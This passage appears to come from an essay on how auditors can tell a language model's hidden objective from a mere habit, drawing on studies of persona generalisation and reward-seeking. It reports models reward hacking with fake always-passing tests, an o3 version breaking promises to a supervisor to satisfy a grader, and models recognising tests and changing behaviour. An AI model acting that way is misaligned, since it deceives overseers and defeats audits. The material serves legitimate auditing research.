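People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. They hope a few modest assumptions of this kind, with enough data, will suffice.

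Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains under several standard assumptions. One of these is that an agent takes better actions more often, but not always. For a single choice without later consequences, it makes the probability of an action $a$ proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If a model writes the chocolate omelette 75% of the time, then

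$$\beta\,(R_{\text{chocolate}}-R_{\text{cheese}})=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.1.$$

Since $\beta$ is positive, the model must prefer chocolate to cheese, which rules out the absurd explanation. The strength of the preference is still unknown, because a mild preference with consistent choices gives the same 75% as a strong one with erratic choices. The formula also can't distinguish a pure habit from a preference, because it treats every uneven pattern as a preference. An auditor who relies on it has therefore assumed the objective that the audit was meant to find.

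Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard assumptions, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if one uses the inferred goal only in the environment it came from, but this is not guaranteed in a new environment. Similarly, an aim to add chocolate and an aim to please reward models could lead to the same recipes but quite different answers about the population of France. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity, so it makes sense for an auditor to vary the requests.

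Inferring a goal from behavior works only if the assumptions about the agent are roughly right. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors about how much an agent cares about the future, or what its actions lead to, can make the inferred goal badly wrong. An auditor of a coding agent could make a similar mistake by assuming that the agent knows which company owns a library.

Auditors of language models can do things that observers of people cannot, such as retraining a copy of the model to hold different beliefs. Four kinds of evidence can help them tell an objective from a habit, though none is conclusive.

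### New cases

A model with an aim should act on it in situations its training never covered. The rebuilt recipe model does this to some extent, since training also raised its use of the held-out biases. But the goblin habit spread to new situations too, so the strength of this evidence depends on how far a habit can spread without an aim.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They told Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to act as a nerdy, playful mentor and always include the word "Goblin", and they kept the answers that did. They then trained small models to imitate these answers, each under one fixed system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), and counted how often the word appeared under other prompts.

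How often the model mentioned goblins outside its training prompt varied widely with the training setup. When trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. In another experiment, a model trained under one of three other prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and only 0.4% elsewhere. But if the model had first been trained to mention goblins without any system prompt, the rate elsewhere after both stages was 68.0%.

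The 68.0% overstates the effect of the model's history, because the earlier training alone had produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under those other prompts. The later training added about 22 points, whereas the same training on a fresh model left the rate at 0.4%. Zhao and colleagues think a behaviour spreads when training changes a default persona that the model uses under all prompts. In support of this, behaviours stayed more confined when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). Their experiments trained models to imitate fixed answers and did not use a reward, so the goblins in OpenAI's much larger models may have spread differently.

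A habit can thus stay within the original kind of request or appear almost everywhere, depending on details of training that an outsider can't see. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that half of all habits spread to the new requests at the full 60% and the other half stay at 10%. Six positive answers out of ten then multiply the odds in favour of an objective by about 2 instead of 1,820, and the odds are still 10 to 1 against one.

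The strength of the evidence also depends on what spreads. A model that mentions goblins under a different prompt is repeating the same word in a new context, which a habit could explain. The recipe model's held-out biases share only a purpose with the ones it was trained on, so they are much harder to explain as a habit. OpenAI's raccoons and trolls fall somewhere in between, because a general tendency to mention odd creatures would explain them.

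For coding agents, the corresponding evidence would be a preference for products owned by the agent's maker that extends to new categories of software. Anthropic owns Bun, but Claude Code's preference for it was much weaker even for package managers. This is mild evidence against a general aim to promote Anthropic's products.

### One beneficiary

When several of a model's unrelated choices all help the same party, they are unlikely to be separate accidents. Chocolate, film tips and needless decimal places have almost nothing in common except that, according to the recipe model's training documents, reward models score them highly.

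There is little to test with coding agents so far. The comparison of Codex and Claude Code includes only one notable product for each company, Statsig and Bun, and one product isn't enough to show a pattern. If a company owned products in six unrelated categories, and each comparison with a rival agent were a fair coin flip, the chance that the company's agent would recommend all six more often than the rival did would be 1 in 64.

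They would probably not be fair coin flips, though. A company's own code and documentation may be common in its training data, which would favour all six products at once. The study of seven models from 2024 suggested something like this for Gemini and Google's services. A reward model biased towards the company's products could also train six separate habits. In either case the choices share a cause in the training, and the model itself need not have any aim. If the developer arranged this on purpose and told nobody, users would still face a hidden objective, although it would be the developer's. Users can't tell from the outputs whether it was on purpose.

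The auditor also has to name the beneficiary before looking at the results. Large technology companies own or invest in so many products that an auditor can usually find one that gains from several choices in any list of odd ones.

### Lost quality

If a model does a task less well in order to make its favoured choice, it is not just breaking a tie between equally good outputs. The recipe model does this when it puts chocolate in sushi rice or leaves out advice to see a doctor.

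Habits can also make answers worse. One of Zhao and colleagues' training answers responds to a question about the time in Perth with the wisdom of the goblins. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function that always passed. Afterwards, the model cheated in this way, with an incorrect solution, in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and not exploit the reward.

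The reward had reinforced this particular trick, so the model may have sacrificed correct answers and disobeyed an explicit instruction merely because it had learned the trick, though its behaviour looks a lot like determination. When a preference makes a model's outputs worse but survives training, the reward may simply have failed to penalize it, or even favoured it.

Including a neutral choice helps distinguish a preference from carelessness. An auditor could give coding agents some projects in which Bun would clearly break something and others in which a popular tool with no link to Anthropic would. If Claude Code recommended both unsuitable tools equally often, the likely cause would be carelessness. If it recommended only Bun, a preference for Bun would be more plausible. The comparison of the two agents can't distinguish these explanations because it used only open-ended requests.

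If the model never gives up quality, this is only weak evidence against an objective, because a model that pursues its objective only when it can do so without lowering quality will pass every test of this kind.

### A change in the presumed benefit

The most direct test is to change what the model believes about who benefits. If it adds chocolate because it believes reward models like chocolate, it should stop when it learns that they no longer do, whereas it should continue if adding chocolate is just a habit.

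Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test along these lines to find out whether models do what they believe a *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards. A model that seeks the grader's reward and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

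In one experiment, two copies of the same model are trained on invented documents such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the first and second copies then use list comprehensions, the gap $R_1-R_2$ measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the users'.

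The method requires documents that describe conflicting preferences. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and the method failed to identify whom a model was trying to please. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used them. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes may infer that users want the same thing and follow the grader's preference for the users' sake.

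Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the outputs of the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers plausibly blame weak training of that version, but the result means that a small gap in favour of the grader is not reliable evidence of an objective to please the grader.

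They then tested versions of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, from a training run without safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table gives the rate of broken promises in about 300 runs per condition:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
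|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of breaking promises would give about the same rate in both columns. The late version's rate changed by 78 percentage points when its beliefs about the grader and the leadership were swapped, which is hard to explain without something like an aim to satisfy the grader. In the experiments on coding style, behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little over training, which is evidence against the alternative that the late version was better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues found no other explanation that accounted for the results.

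The same test helps distinguish a learned trick from a broader aim. On one coding-style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Training to cheat apparently taught gpt-oss-120b much more than one trick, and taught Kimi less. Even a large gap doesn't show whether the grader's approval is a model's final goal or a means to another one. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

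The news articles that attributed a new preference to a reward model were a mild version of this test for the recipe model, and they had only a small, uncertain effect on the public Llama model. A stronger version would train one copy of the model on documents stating that reward models still favor chocolate, and another on documents stating that they no longer do. If both copies kept adding chocolate at the same rate, adding it would look like a habit, regardless of why the model first learned it.

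For coding agents, OpenAI could own Statsig and Anthropic a competing product in one set of documents, with the ownership reversed in the other. If an agent recommended Statsig equally often in both cases, the owner would not be the reason. If the rates differed, there could still be an innocent explanation, because an agent might reasonably expect its developer's own product to work better with it. Acquisitions provide a natural version of the test. If a Claude model whose training data end before Anthropic bought Bun recommends Bun as often as later models do, ownership can't be the reason.

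Outsiders usually can't train Codex or Claude Code on invented documents. They could describe the new ownership in a prompt, but the agent may not believe it or may recognize it as a test.

### Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use

Models sometimes recognize tests. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues collected, a model decides to follow the users' preference because it thinks graders will reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treats the conflict between grader and users as a test and submits code in the users' style. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common this is. Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognized a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt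 nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an audit measures a mixture of two kinds of behaviour. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a new model uses chocolate in 15% of recipes in ordinary use, but only at the older model's rate of 5% when it recognizes an audit. If it recognizes 80% of the auditor's requests, the auditor will see a rate of

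$$0.8\cdot 5\%+0.2\cdot 15\%=7\%.$$

By the earlier sample-size calculation, the auditor then needs about 2,210 recipes from each model instead of 141. If the model recognizes every request, no number of recipes will be enough.

Samples of real conversations largely avoid this problem, and OpenAI had such samples in the goblin case. An outsider would need users to donate their conversations, and those who agree may not be typical.

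An audit can also differ from ordinary use even when the model does not detect the audit. Auditors often send short, tidy requests through an API, while users have long conversations under a company's system prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with three training prompts, an auditor using other prompts would have found goblins in 0.4% of answers, while users with the original prompt would have seen them in 63.8%.
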